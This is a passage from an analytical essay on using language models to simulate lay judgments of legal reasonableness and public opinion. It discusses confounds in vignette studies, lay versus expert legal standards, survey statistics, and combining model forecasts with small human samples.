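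This is good evidence against word-for-word recall, but the new stories closely resembled the old ones. Both sets used the same four themes, and in the restaurant story a squawking parrot replaced a naughty monkey. A model that had learned the pattern from the published study could have applied it to the new stories.

Posner and Saran could not write a new case, because they would have had no judges' answers to compare with the model's. They relied instead on GPT-5's failure to identify the materials. That failure makes memorisation less likely, but a model can learn from a text without being able to identify it.

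Arbel's main safeguard is to measure the difference in ratings between two versions of a vignette. A model may have learned from court cases that a careful owner salts an icy path, and this could raise its rating of anyone who doesn't. If the rating rises equally in both versions, the difference is unaffected. But a model that had learned from Jaeger's article that custom matters more than cost could reproduce the very difference Arbel was measuring.

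A model may also guess what the experimenter wants. Arbel uses separate sessions so that the model cannot compare versions of a vignette, but a single version can still contain clues. If a vignette about a lawsuit includes the exact percentage of companies taking a precaution, that detail suggests that the percentage is important. Arbel accepts that such clues may still have some influence.

To test for this, Nunes and colleagues gave models instructions about time pressure from an earlier experiment on people. Being told to hurry leaves a person less time to think but doesn't change how long a model can take, so any change in the model's answers is a response to the words. Some models' answers didn't change. Others changed in the same way people's had, most noticeably those of smaller models, and these changes depended heavily on how the rest of the prompt was worded. A model that responds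 to being told to hurry in this way may also answer like a juror because it is reproducing how jurors are expected to behave.

### The facts that nobody stated

Changing one detail of a story may also change what a model assumes about the rest of the situation. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) told GPT-4o mini the current price of a grocery product and asked it to fill in what it had paid last time. The higher the current price, the higher the past price it gave, although changing today's price in an experiment cannot change what a shopper paid last month. The model also assumed that competing products cost more when the current price was higher.

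This distorted the model's predictions. Gui and Toubia asked 991 people whether they would buy each of 40 products at randomly chosen prices, and fewer said yes at higher prices. But the model's simulated shoppers were most willing to buy at middling prices. A high price is a weaker reason not to buy if it makes a shopper assume that everything else is expensive too.

Something similar could have happened with the chemical trucks. A model told that 90% of companies buy the reinforced version may infer that the industry's safety body recommends it, or that earlier explosions were in the news. Its rating of the haulage firm would then reflect those assumptions as well as custom. People fill in gaps too, so the comparison with jurors is fair only if jurors and models fill them in similarly.

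Stating the missing facts is an obvious solution, but it can lead the model to give those facts too much weight. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. Arbel's personas keep a character's age, income and politics the same in every version, which helps, but those details may also influence the model more than they would a real juror.

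Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model how the experiment works, including that the price is random and what range it comes from. This reduced prediction errors by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model. However, their prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, which may account for some of the improvement.

Posner and Saran followed this advice when they told GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and that the court, the location and the parties' characters were deliberate choices it should take as given. Its score stayed perfect, which suggests that imagined facts were not driving its decisions. A full case file also leaves less to imagine. But telling a model that it is in an experiment on judging could itself encourage it to follow the law, and this check could not detect such an effect because GPT-5's score was already perfect. Repeating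 the check with a model that often departed from the law, such as Llama 4 Scout, would be more informative.

Gui and Toubia's remedy conflicts with Arbel's. Arbel's separate sessions hide the experimental design so that the model cannot adjust its answers to it, while Gui and Toubia reveal the design so that the model does not misinterpret it. Researchers could run the same vignettes both ways and see whether the answers differ.

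### An experiment that would separate the causes

The shopkeeper's sign could be the basis of a better test. Suppose the base weighs nineteen kilos, and a freak gust still blows the sign into a cyclist. Half the participants read only this story, and the other half also read a city rule that anyone whose sign has a base under twenty kilos must pay for any harm the sign does. Both groups then decide whether the shopkeeper should pay. Read strictly, the rule requires the shopkeeper to pay, but many people who hadn't seen it might excuse a shopkeeper who took so much care.

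The study would test lay people, lawyers, base models and the assistants built from them. Each assistant would answer as a judge, as a citizen and with no assigned role, with and without reasoning first. The researchers would need several new stories of this kind and should not publish them until the models had answered.

| Possible cause of strictness | What the results would show |
|---|---|
| The supplied law | Base models and assistants both become strict when the rule appears |
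| The role | An assistant is stricter as a judge than as a citizen, with the same text |
| Post-training | An assistant is stricter than its own base model, with the same text |
| Reasoning | An assistant is stricter when it reasons first |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they could depend on each other. For example, the role of judge might matter only when there is a rule to apply.

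Base models are hard to test because they continue a text and do not reliably follow instructions. Binz and colleagues solved this by writing each experiment as a transcript and checking which answer the model gave the highest probability of coming next. But the format can affect the result. When Reblitz-Richardson presented the situations to Ai2's assistants as plain text, without the usual markers of a conversation, the gap between their judgments and actions reversed in the versions with no pressure. The assistants in the new experiment should therefore answer in both formats, because otherwise an effect of the format could look like an effect of post-training.

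The lay people's answers may matter most. Law students followed precedent in the war crimes appeal, and ordinary consumers treat fine print as binding even when a salesperson has lied about it. If lay people also make the shopkeeper pay once they have read the rule, then a model that gives the same answer is not departing from lay judgment to follow the law.

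## When should the law follow lay judgment, and when expert judgment?

Even a model that copied lay judgment perfectly would help a court only where the legal question depends on what lay people think. Judges disagree about which questions do, and they sometimes make claims about what lay people think without consulting any.

In the mid-1990s, Pepsi let customers exchange points from its packaging for merchandise. A television commercial showed a teenager with a T-shirt for 75 points, a leather jacket for 1,450 and a Harrier fighter jet for 7,000,000. Customers could also buy points for ten cents each. John Leonard raised about $700,000, sent Pepsi a cheque and asked for the jet, which cost roughly $23 million. Pepsi replied that the jet was a joke.

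The resulting case, *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999; reprinted in Mark's *Contracts Class Simulation*, 2024), depended partly on whether a reasonable person would have taken the commercial seriously. Leonard argued that federal judges come from too narrow a part of society to know, and wanted a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation". He also wanted to find out how other viewers had responded. Judge Kimba Wood refused both requests. She reasoned that even if other people had believed the offer, that would not make the belief any more or less reasonable. She ruled that "no reasonable, objective person" would have understood the commercial as an offer, and the Second Circuit affirmed her decision for largely the same reasons in *John D.R. Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (2000).

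Wood's ruling could be a prediction that no sensible viewer would believe the offer, in which case real viewers' reactions are evidence. Or it could be a judgment that nobody ought to rely on such a commercial, in which case it doesn't matter how many viewers believed it. She refused to consider other viewers' reactions, which fits the judgment, but her wording sounds like the prediction. Arbel thinks courts often shift between the two, and that they would have to say which they mean if there were a cheap way to measure lay opinion.

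It would not have won Leonard the jet, because Wood also held that advertisements are generally not offers and that Leonard lacked the signed document New York required for a contract to sell goods for $500 or more.

### Three views of the reasonable person

On a descriptive view, the reasonable person summarises what people in a community do or believe. The simplest version equates reasonable conduct with average conduct. Tobia and colleagues call this plainly false, and it has few defenders, because a whole trade can be careless. Shared norms are a more plausible basis. Most drivers on a road may speed past a school and still agree that drivers should slow down there. Mark Geistfeld argues that jurors' own understanding of the duty largely determines what reasonable care is, and Catharine Wells and Cristina Tilley also give community standards a central place in accident law. The best argument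 for this view is that judges tell jurors to apply "ordinary care" and explain little further, so jurors have to rely on their ordinary idea of it.

By contrast, Miller and Perry (2012) argue in *The Reasonable Person* that only normative definitions are logically acceptable. A normative definition sets out what people ought to do, according to a principle that somebody must defend. Richard Posner and other economists of law use the principle that benefits should exceed costs, while the philosopher Arthur Ripstein holds that people should live by terms that all could accept as free and equal persons. The best reason to prefer a normative definition is that a standard taken entirely from practice could never condemn that practice, a point Hand also made about the tugs without radios.

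The UK Supreme Court adopted a normative view in *Healthcare at Home Ltd v The Common Services Agency (Scotland)* (2014). A company had lost its bid to keep supplying medical services to Scottish health authorities (UK Supreme Court press summary, 2014). European law required award criteria that all "reasonably well-informed and normally diligent" bidders would interpret in the same way. Lord Reed compared this imaginary bidder to the reasonable man, whom English lawyers picture as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus, an ordinary London bus. He wrote that evidence from real passengers about how they would have acted would be "beside the point", even if a party could prove that those passengers were reasonable. Judges may need evidence about the circumstances, but they must apply the standard themselves.

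Reed stated this about the reasonable man in general. But he drew his reasons for an objective standard from public contracts, where bidders need equal treatment and legal certainty, and courts must review complaints quickly. Those reasons carry less weight in a dispute about a misleading label, where the harm comes from what real buyers believe. Other legal systems also give public opinion a larger role. According to Tobia and colleagues, the Dutch Civil Code says judges should take the general public's opinions into account when deciding what is reasonable and fair.

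On a mixed view, reasonableness combines what is common with what is good. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 of the "ideal average prudent man", and Benjamin Zipursky and Tobia have defended the view more recently. This view best fits the evidence on how people use the word "reasonable", since they tend to put the reasonable wait for a trial between the average wait and the ideal one.

It is also popular among legal scholars. In the survey of law professors mentioned earlier (Martínez and Tobia, 2023, *What Do Law Professors Believe about Law and the Legal Academy?*), 84% accepted custom and 70% accepted goodness, so at least 54% must have accepted both. By contrast, 56% of the answers were against efficiency. A model that matches legal scholars on reasonableness would therefore often differ from economists, although both groups are experts.

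The survey has limits. Martínez and Tobia emailed 3,246 professors at fifty highly ranked law schools, and 17% took part. Another 112 joined through a public link. Those who took part may care more about legal theory than those who did not. The professors could also accept several considerations without saying how much each should count.

The mixed view has the same gap. If a precaution is cheap and effective but almost nobody takes it, custom and goodness lead to opposite answers, and the mixed view includes no rule for choosing between them. Even if the view describes how people judge, it doesn't follow that courts should judge the same way. Tobia defended it in 2018 as both a description and a recommendation, but in their later ten-country article, Tobia and colleagues take no position on whether the law should adopt the ordinary concept.

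### Why follow lay people?

People can obey only the law they can find out about, and few have studied negligence law. If "reasonable care" means roughly what they already think it means, they have fair notice of it without a lawyer. Fair notice therefore makes lay opinion important for an unwritten standard, but much less important for a published rule. For example, drivers can obey a posted speed limit of 20 even if most of them would have chosen 30.

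A second argument is about legitimacy. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who regard legal authorities as legitimate are less likely to break the law, and Arbel argues that people need to understand the law in order to trust it. But people can understand a decision without agreeing with it, and they may accept a ruling they dislike because the court listened to both sides and explained itself. Legitimacy therefore does not require courts to match public opinion in every case.

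American law also gives lay people authority directly. Juries usually decide whether a litigant acted reasonably, and one historical reason for having them was to check abuses of government power. That reason does not easily extend to polls or models. Jurors hear both sides, receive instructions and have to persuade one another, while survey respondents usually read a few paragraphs and answer alone.

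Another reason to follow lay judgment is distrust of elite intuition, which was Leonard's complaint and which some judges share. In *Koehn v. Delta Outsource Group* (2019), a debt collection case that Arbel cites, a federal appeals court admitted that judges are "not necessarily good proxies" for unsophisticated consumers. Another appeals court wrote in *Gallagher v. Delaney* (1998) that a jury was particularly appropriate because a federal judge lacks the current experience needed to interpret the sexual dynamics of a workplace. Leonard relied on *Gallagher*, but Wood answered that courts routinely decide how a reasonable person would understand an offer.

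This may be the best of the four arguments, because it assumes only that judges are often wrong about what lay people think, which researchers can check. It does not depend on lay people being wise.

### Why follow experts?

Lay people can be wrong about risk. In a 1996 experiment by Susan and Gary LaBine, which Tobia and colleagues describe, people acting as jurors read how therapists had assessed a possibly dangerous patient. When the patient later became violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% when no violence followed and 9% when the story left out the outcome. The therapist could not have known the outcome when making the assessment, so it should not affect jurors' judgment of whether the assessment was careful. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once it has happened.

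The psychologists Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman argue that such reactions can be useful, because punishing people for bad outcomes can teach them to take more care. That might justify making the therapist pay, but it does not make the violence any easier to foresee. A court that wants to encourage worthwhile precautions has good reason to correct for hindsight.

Lay people can be wrong about their rights too. Consumers who think a hidden fee binds them often do not know about the statutes against deceptive business practices. If courts enforced such fees because consumers expect them to, sellers would profit from the ignorance that the statutes are meant to counteract.

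Expert standards may also be more efficient, since jurors tended to condemn companies for omitting a common precaution even after reading that it cost more than the harm it prevented. Consistency is a weaker reason to trust experts. The federal judges in Klerman and Spamann's accident case often departed from the law. They did so less often when they had to apply Wyoming's fixed rule, so the clarity of the rule may have mattered more than the judges' training.

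Courts may also need to depart from lay judgment to protect minorities, even when lay people have all the facts. Suppose most residents of a town think it reasonable for the police to search the homes of an unpopular religious group. A constitutional right against unreasonable searches would not protect that group if courts let majority opinion decide what was unreasonable. Arbel accepts that equality and constitutional limits regularly require courts to resist majority opinion.

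The legal scholar Felipe Jiménez raises a more general objection in *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* (2021). Folk jurisprudence studies how ordinary people understand legal concepts. In one of its best-known claims, Joshua Knobe and Scott Shapiro argue that judges use the same criteria as the ordinary concept of causation when they decide whether an act was the "proximate cause" of a harm, meaning close enough to it for liability. Jiménez doubts that lay intuitions can settle such questions, because "proximate cause" is a technical term and a survey about it might show only how people understand an unfamiliar phrase.

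But as Arbel points out, Jiménez agrees that some legal concepts, including reasonableness, "invite or require the use of lay understandings" for at least part of their meaning. So even a critic of folk jurisprudence allows lay evidence on the concept that researchers have most often tested with models.

### Whose judgment counts as ordinary?

For most of its history, the "reasonable person" was the "reasonable man". Much of continental Europe and Latin America used the "good father of the family" instead. France dropped that phrase from its law in 2014, and Quebec and Belgium have also replaced it. But lawmakers often stressed that the new terms meant the same as the old one, so the new names did not in themselves change whose conduct served as the model.

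Critics argue that "ordinary" has often meant what is ordinary for the dominant group. Feminist scholars such as Martha Chamallas made this argument about harassment cases, where conduct that many men considered harmless could look threatening to the women it was aimed at. In *How Do People Come to Judge What Is "Reasonable"?*, Spruill and Lewis (2023) offer a psychological explanation, which is that people in different social positions have different information, so they start from different assumptions about what is reasonable and interpret new facts differently. Someone whose neighbours have had bad experiences with the police may think it reasonable to walk away from an officer, while someone without that knowledge may find it only suspicious. The article bases this framework on earlier research but does not test it.

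A standard of ordinary behaviour can exclude people whether lay people or experts set it. The legal scholar Mayo Moran observes that the reasonable person often looks suspiciously like the judge. A judge's idea of ordinary behaviour may exclude even more people than the majority's.

Lay people also disagree about how far the standard should reflect a defendant's own characteristics. In one story from the experiments by Wu and colleagues, Nadia's husband, who has been to jail for abusing her, comes home drunk and hits her, and she shoots him. The question is whether jurors should imagine a reasonable person in her place or a reasonable woman. Across eleven stories, participants rated a generic reasonable person at 68 out of 100 as the right standard. Standards based on a demographic trait, such as being a woman, averaged 55, and those based on tastes or personality averaged 52. Participants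 were more divided than these averages suggest, because many ratings were close to 0 or 100.

A model that gives the most common answer would repeat the exclusion, and Patel and colleagues found that models' numbers were already slightly closer to some groups' numbers than to others'. Part of the remedy is to ask the relevant group. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, judges an advertisement aimed at children, the elderly or the terminally ill by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. This helps where the law singles out an audience, but it cannot settle a case like Nadia's, where the dispute is about which group's experience should count.

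### What each kind of legal test requires of a model

Arbel divides legal tests of reasonableness into three kinds. Descriptive tests depend on what people think, as when a court asks whether an advertisement misleads reasonable consumers. Normative tests, such as the Hand formula, depend on a principle. Mixed tests, such as those for consent and for negligence as a whole, depend on both.

One product can raise all three kinds of question. Suppose a company sells 10,000 electric heaters with the label "Safe to leave on overnight". Thirty-five percent of buyers think this means the heater switches itself off if it falls over. It does not. A switch that does this would cost $4 per heater. Without it, one heater in 10,000 starts a fire that does $60,000 of harm. Only one manufacturer in ten fits the switch.

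A regulator who wants to know whether the label is misleading needs a model that agrees with buyers. If the regulator is only choosing the clearer of two labels, the model only has to pick the one that most buyers find clearer. To estimate how many buyers are misled, it must also match the share of buyers who give each answer. Because 65% of buyers read the label correctly, a model that always gave the most common answer would produce an estimate of zero. A model that reads like a careful lawyer could make the same mistake, because nothing on the label is about the heater falling over. If the regulator relied on either model, 3,500 buyers would go on sleeping next to a heater that they wrongly expect to switch itself off if it falls over.

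Whether the switch is worth its cost is a different matter. Fitting it to all 10,000 heaters would cost $40,000 and prevent an expected $60,000 of harm, so omitting it is negligent under the Hand formula. A model that judged like Jaeger's jurors would be more likely to excuse the company, because few manufacturers fit the switch. A company that relied on its advice would save $40,000 and leave other people with $60,000 of expected losses. The model could also err in the other direction: if the switch cost $9 and nine manufacturers in ten fitted it, it would tend to condemn a company for not spending $90,000 to prevent $60,000 of harm.

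For this purpose the model should agree with the formula. Its verdict should change when the price of the switch passes $6, but not when the switch becomes more common. Reproducing the variety of human answers would make it worse, because the calculation has one correct result. The lay-like model that was right about the label is therefore unsuitable for judging the switch.

The purpose matters as well as the subject. If somebody sues over a fire, the company's lawyer may want to predict what a jury will say about the switch, and the lay-like model is again the better choice for that. Arbel also sees a use for lay answers in normative cases, because a court that departs from them can say openly that it is making a value choice.

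On consent, a model should agree with lay people about some questions and with the law about others. Suppose a university lends the heaters to volunteers and tells them that it is studying comfort, when it is recording how often they go out and leave the heater on. An ethics board might ask a model whether the volunteers would say that they had consented, and the answer should match what lay people would say. The board might also ask whether the volunteers were entitled to know the real purpose, and that answer should match the legal rules on research.

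A model with only lay judgment would probably report that most people see consent here, since Sommers found that most people think consent survives deception. If the board took that as the answer to both questions, it might let the study go ahead without the waiver that American federal rules require for such deception, and the volunteers would lose a protection they may not know they have. According to Tobia and colleagues, Sommers thinks the law should be less forgiving of serious deception than lay people are.

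A model that applied only the legal view would mislead the board in another way. It would predict that volunteers who learned the truth would say they had never consented, so the board might rely on complaints to reveal abuse. But people who believe they consented have less reason to complain. The models Arbel tested could encourage this mistake, because their answers attributed much less consent after a lie than people's answers did. A board could reduce the risk by asking the two questions in separate sessions and checking the answer about volunteers against a small survey of real volunteers.

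## Can a model's answers serve as evidence of what the public thinks?

Researchers can learn what ten thousand heater buyers think by surveying a hundred of them chosen at random, but not by asking a model the same question ten thousand times, however human its answers sound. The model's answers can at best forecast what a survey would find, and how much to trust that forecast depends on how accurately the model has predicted survey results on similar questions.

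### What makes a survey evidence

A survey starts with a defined population, such as everyone who bought a particular heater. Researchers then draw a sample in which every member has a known chance of selection. Because chance decides who is selected, they can estimate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. If half of all buyers misread the label, the share who did so will be between 40% and 60% in about 95% of random samples of 100 buyers.

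Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey of American adults. Pew sampled 5,854 members of a randomly recruited panel, and 5,119 of them answered. The margin of error was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, but the response rate was only 3% when counting people who had refused to join the panel or had since left it. The margin of error accounts for chance in sampling, but not for any differences between the people who responded and everyone else.

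Many of the human answers that researchers have compared with models come from weaker samples. Jaeger and Patel and colleagues recruited people who had signed up to paid-task websites. Pew Research Center (2026) warns that online samples of volunteers are the most exposed to bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer properly. Such samples can mislead too, but most of their answers at least come from members of the public.

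### Ten thousand answers from one model

Suppose 50% of buyers think the heater switches itself off if it falls over, and a model gives that answer in 60% of its runs. The table shows the range that a standard 95% margin of error would typically give.

| Number of answers | Survey of random buyers | Repeated runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 57% to 63% |
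| 10,000 | 49% to 51% | 59% to 61% |

Surveying more people brings the result closer to the truth, whereas running the model more times brings its result closer to its own average of 60%. The model's average squared error is the variance of a single answer divided by the number of answers, plus the square of the bias, which here is the ten-point gap. Extra runs shrink only the variance term, so after 10,000 runs the bias makes up more than 99% of the error.

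Hou and Wang (2026) work through a smaller gap in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, with the public at 45% and the model at 50%. A 95% interval contains the public's true figure 81% of the time with 100 runs, but only 11% of the time with 1,000. Verasight, a firm that surveys people, reports the same problem in practice in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

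The model's runs alone can't reveal the bias. A model that answers yes 60% of the time will do so whether 50% or 80% of buyers agree, and only asking buyers can show which figure is right. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measuring something that exists from forecasting something that hasn't happened yet. He sees nothing wrong with forecasting an election without talking to voters. But the ballot count will show whether that forecast was right, whereas nobody will find out how buyers read a label unless somebody asks them.

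### How far off are the forecasts?

Argyle and colleagues, who introduced silicon sampling, had encouraging early results, reproducing some patterns of American political opinion. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's answers could be close to people's on average but varied too little. The paper also compared regression coefficients, which describe how opinions vary with traits such as age or party. According to Hou and Wang, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones.

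The Pew Research Center published one of the largest recent tests, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, in September 2026. Smith and colleagues (2026) had "digital twins", simulated people with detailed profiles, answer three recent questionnaires. Hou and Wang report that across nearly 300 questions, the share of twins choosing an answer differed from the share of human respondents by about 12 percentage points on average.

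*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) offers one way to interpret that error, by measuring a model's accuracy as the number of real respondents who would do equally well. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, a random sample of 11 people also misses by about 12 points on average. Chief Justice Roberts's suggested poll of 100 people would miss by about 4 points.

Accuracy also depends on how familiar the question is. The system that Verasight tested came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight and Pew both depend on surveying people, so neither is disinterested. But *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a study by university researchers, also found large errors, though with small or older models. On one of its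 three questions, which asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major cases, the best of four methods missed the average answer by 20%, or about 0.7 points on a four-point scale.

Models' weakness on unfamiliar questions is a serious problem for legal uses because a lawsuit usually depends on a question that no pollster has asked. A model's answers can also miss changes in public opinion that occur after its training data end. If the news has since reported a series of heater fires, buyers may read the label more warily than the model predicts. Supplying current news did not help the system that Verasight tested.

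Errors can be larger for particular groups than for the public as a whole. Smith and colleagues found the worst results for groups such as Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, they add that the simulated people exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Verasight found the opposite distortion, with simulated answers for every party too close to an even split. Those answers were off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. Since systems err in opposite directions, no standard adjustment can correct them all.

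An accurate estimate for the whole public can hide errors about the groups within it. In an example from Hou and Wang, 30% of one group and 70% of an equally large second group agree with a statement. A model that estimates 50% for both groups is exactly right about the public but wrong by 20 percentage points about each group. A regulator who needs to know how elderly buyers read an advertisement could not detect such an error from the overall figure.

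Most of this evidence is American. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites an earlier study of Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that the best model reached 52.1% accuracy on Mandarin-language survey questions, and describes this as too low to replace a survey.

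A model's answer can depend on the format of a question as well as its content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) gave models questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and found that the order and labels of the options influenced the answers. When they shuffled the options, many models moved closer to choosing each one equally often. Part of what looked like an opinion was therefore a preference for a label or position. Question design affects people too, but Hou and Wang report that Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) found that models did not reliably react to it the way people do.

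Two kinds of study give better results. Park and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of 1,052 American adults. With only demographic details, the simulations matched people's answers to new survey questions 60.4% of the time. Adding interviews and earlier survey answers raised this to 72.8%, not far below the 79.5% of answers that people repeated when asked again. A bank of such interviews might be useful for many later legal questions, but someone has to conduct them first.

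Models have also done fairly well at predicting the effects of experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the observed effects in their main set of American experiments. But the predicted effects were too large. When GPT-4 predicted an effect of ten points, the real one was typically between five and six. In a second set of very large studies, the correlation was only 0.39. In the main set, as in Arbel's results, the direction of the predicted effects was more reliable than their size, so a model could help choose which labels to test on real buyers.

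### Many models are not many people

Running several models instead of one may not be much closer to consulting a crowd. Patel and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found an "Artificial Hivemind" in which models repeated themselves and different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

Similarity between models matters because averaging their answers reduces error only when their errors differ. Suppose K models are equally accurate on average, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r. Their average is then as accurate as that of K / (1 + (K − 1)r) models with unrelated errors. If r is 0.5, averaging 26 models is only as accurate as averaging 1.9 unrelated ones, and even an unlimited number would match only two. In a random sample of 26 people, r is zero, so all 26 count as unrelated.

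*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* cites a 2026 study by Zerhoudi, which compared six models and found that agreement between models can hide errors they share. A lawyer who reports that six chatbots gave the same reading of a clause may therefore be reporting a mistake that all six made.

Someone who wants a forecast may do better by asking for it directly. When Jang and colleagues asked a model once for the whole distribution of people's answers, the result was less than half as far from the human results as when they added up repeated answers. Repeated sampling also got worse with each stage of post-training. Asking directly does not always work, since GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed close to 50% for almost every possible vehicle. But the answer is at least recognizable as a single forecast and is less likely to be mistaken for a survey of ten thousand people.

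### What changes when somebody wants to win

A researcher who chooses a bad prompt usually does so by mistake, but a lawyer may choose it because it helps the client. Suppose every combination of model and wording has a 10% chance of giving a misleading answer in the client's favour. If errors are unrelated across combinations, a lawyer who tries 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one such answer. Shared errors would lower that chance. But some pairs of wordings, as in the trampoline case, produce such different answers that the lawyer would need to do little searching.

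A lawyer can run twenty prompts for very little money and show the court only the helpful answers. Lawyers can also commission several surveys and hide the unhelpful ones, but each survey takes time and money, and its invoices and respondents are evidence that it took place. The other side can run its own prompts, but if they give the opposite answer, the court has two conflicting predictions of public opinion and no survey to show which is right.

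The parties could prevent some of this by agreeing on the models, wordings and number of runs before anyone sees an answer, and by disclosing every result. They could also include questions with known survey results, to test whether the method works. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report from the professional association of American pollsters, acknowledges that existing standards do not fully address the problems AI creates for surveys. Whether a court should admit the answers is a separate legal question.

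Even a forecast made in good faith depends on how the company post-trained the model and how the user worded the prompt. It can look more neutral than it is because the program has no stake in the case and a figure such as 61.3% seems more objective than a judge's hunch. If judges have to explain why they depart from simulated lay opinion, as Arbel hopes, a judge who read the public correctly may have to justify disagreeing with a mistaken simulation.

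Models may also influence the opinions that they later forecast. If chatbots tell millions of customers that hidden fees are not binding, more customers may come to believe it. A later survey would then correctly show that the public agrees with the models, but a few companies' training decisions would have helped to set the standard that courts attribute to ordinary people.

AI-generated survey answers could also make a model seem to match public opinion when it doesn't. Pew Research Center describes how somebody with five AI accounts, each completing 200 online surveys a day at $1 a survey, might earn $30,000 a month. If researchers used such surveys to check a model, they would partly be comparing it with other models and might overestimate its accuracy. Randomly recruited panels are much harder to exploit because nobody can join them repeatedly or choose to take surveys all day.

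### Better than a judge's guess?

Defenders of models can accept all these faults and still point out that a court would otherwise usually rely on a judge's guess, as in the Pepsi case, rather than a good survey. Better evidence can be expensive. Arbel cites an estimate of $65,000 for a federal government survey and prices of up to $60,000 for a mock trial. American agencies also need central approval before they collect information from ten or more people, a process that includes 60 days of public comment.

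A judge's guess has a known weakness called false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's view. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) describes this tendency in people reading contract clauses. Two judges with opposite readings of "flood" may therefore each feel sure that most people agree with them, though at most one can be right. Arbel also cites Simpson and colleagues (2020), who found that people judging harmful conduct rely more on what they themselves would have done than on the standard of a reasonably prudent person.

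A judge's own reading is evidence of what the public thinks, but only about as much as a poll of one person who wasn't chosen at random. A model's forecast that is as accurate as a sample of 11 people looks like better evidence. But this comparison may underrate judges, who can hear arguments and try to imagine how other people would read the text. It may also overstate the models' accuracy, because the 12-point error comes from general survey questions and the error on disputed clauses could be larger.

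Nobody seems to have directly compared how well judges and models predict lay people's answers. The closest evidence is Martínez's finding that courts matched the lay majority no better than GPT-4 did. But those courts were using arguments and precedents to decide what the law required, not trying to predict a survey. For a proper test, researchers could ask both judges and models what percentage of people would accept each reading of a few dozen clauses, then survey the public.

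How accurate a forecast must be also depends on how divided people are. If 85% of buyers read a label one way, a forecast that is off by 12 points still identifies the majority reading. If 55% do, the same error can make it pick the wrong one. A model is therefore more useful for warning a judge that their reading is unusual than for settling a question on which people are almost evenly split.

Cost is also a weaker reason to rely on a model than it sounds. Patel and colleagues paid participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took under seven minutes. That came to about $1.40 each, or roughly $700 for all 500, before the website's fees. Such a sample is not random, but many parties who can afford a lawsuit can afford a similar survey. The case for relying on a model alone is stronger when even a survey like this is impractical, as in a small claim or an early check of a judge's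 intuition.

### Correcting a model with a hundred people

Researchers can combine answers from people and models. Prediction-powered inference uses a model's predictions for a large group and corrects them with answers from a small random sample of people. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace the idea to older survey methods that used other information to make estimates more precise.

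Suppose a regulator knows the age, income and type of home of all 10,000 buyers of a heater. A model uses these details to predict whether each buyer thinks the heater switches itself off, and it predicts yes for 20% of them. The regulator then asks 100 random buyers the same question and compares their answers with the model's predictions for those people.

| | Model predicted yes | Model predicted no | Total |
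|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer said yes | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Buyer said no | 7 | 57 | 64 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

In the sample, 36% of buyers said yes but the model predicted 22%, which was 14 points too low. Adding 14 points to the model's 20% estimate for all buyers gives a corrected estimate of 34%. The correction would work equally well on average if the model were 40 points too high, because the sample measures the bias directly.

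Removing the bias does not guarantee a more precise estimate. The model was wrong about 28 of the 100 buyers, and those errors make the correction uncertain. The variance of the buyers' answers is 0.2304, while the variance of the differences between their answers and the model's predictions is 0.2604. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as an ordinary survey of 88 people, so the regulator would have done better to use the 100 buyers' answers alone.

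Analysts can fix this by giving the predictions less weight. With a weight of λ, the estimate is λ times the average prediction for all buyers, plus the sample's average answer, minus λ times the sample's average prediction. If λ is 0.4, this gives 0.4 × 20% + (36% − 0.4 × 22%), or 35.2%. The variance of the difference between each person's answer and λ times the prediction for that person falls to 0.2012, which makes the estimate as precise as a survey of roughly 115 people. Analysts use the sample to choose the λ that makes this variance as small as possible.

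Krsteski and colleagues found similar results in their experiments. The models' answers alone missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. A tuned correction using 100 human answers reduced the error to about 3% to 5%. But the tuned estimates were at most 14% more efficient than the same human answers alone, so most of the accuracy came from those 100 people. When the correction gave the models' predictions full weight, it had the same effect, on average, as discarding about a third or more of the human sample.

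Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. On average, using conventional statistical models trained on survey answers improved the estimates as much as surveying about 7% to 12% more people would have. The improvement from the best language models was equivalent to surveying less than 3% more people.

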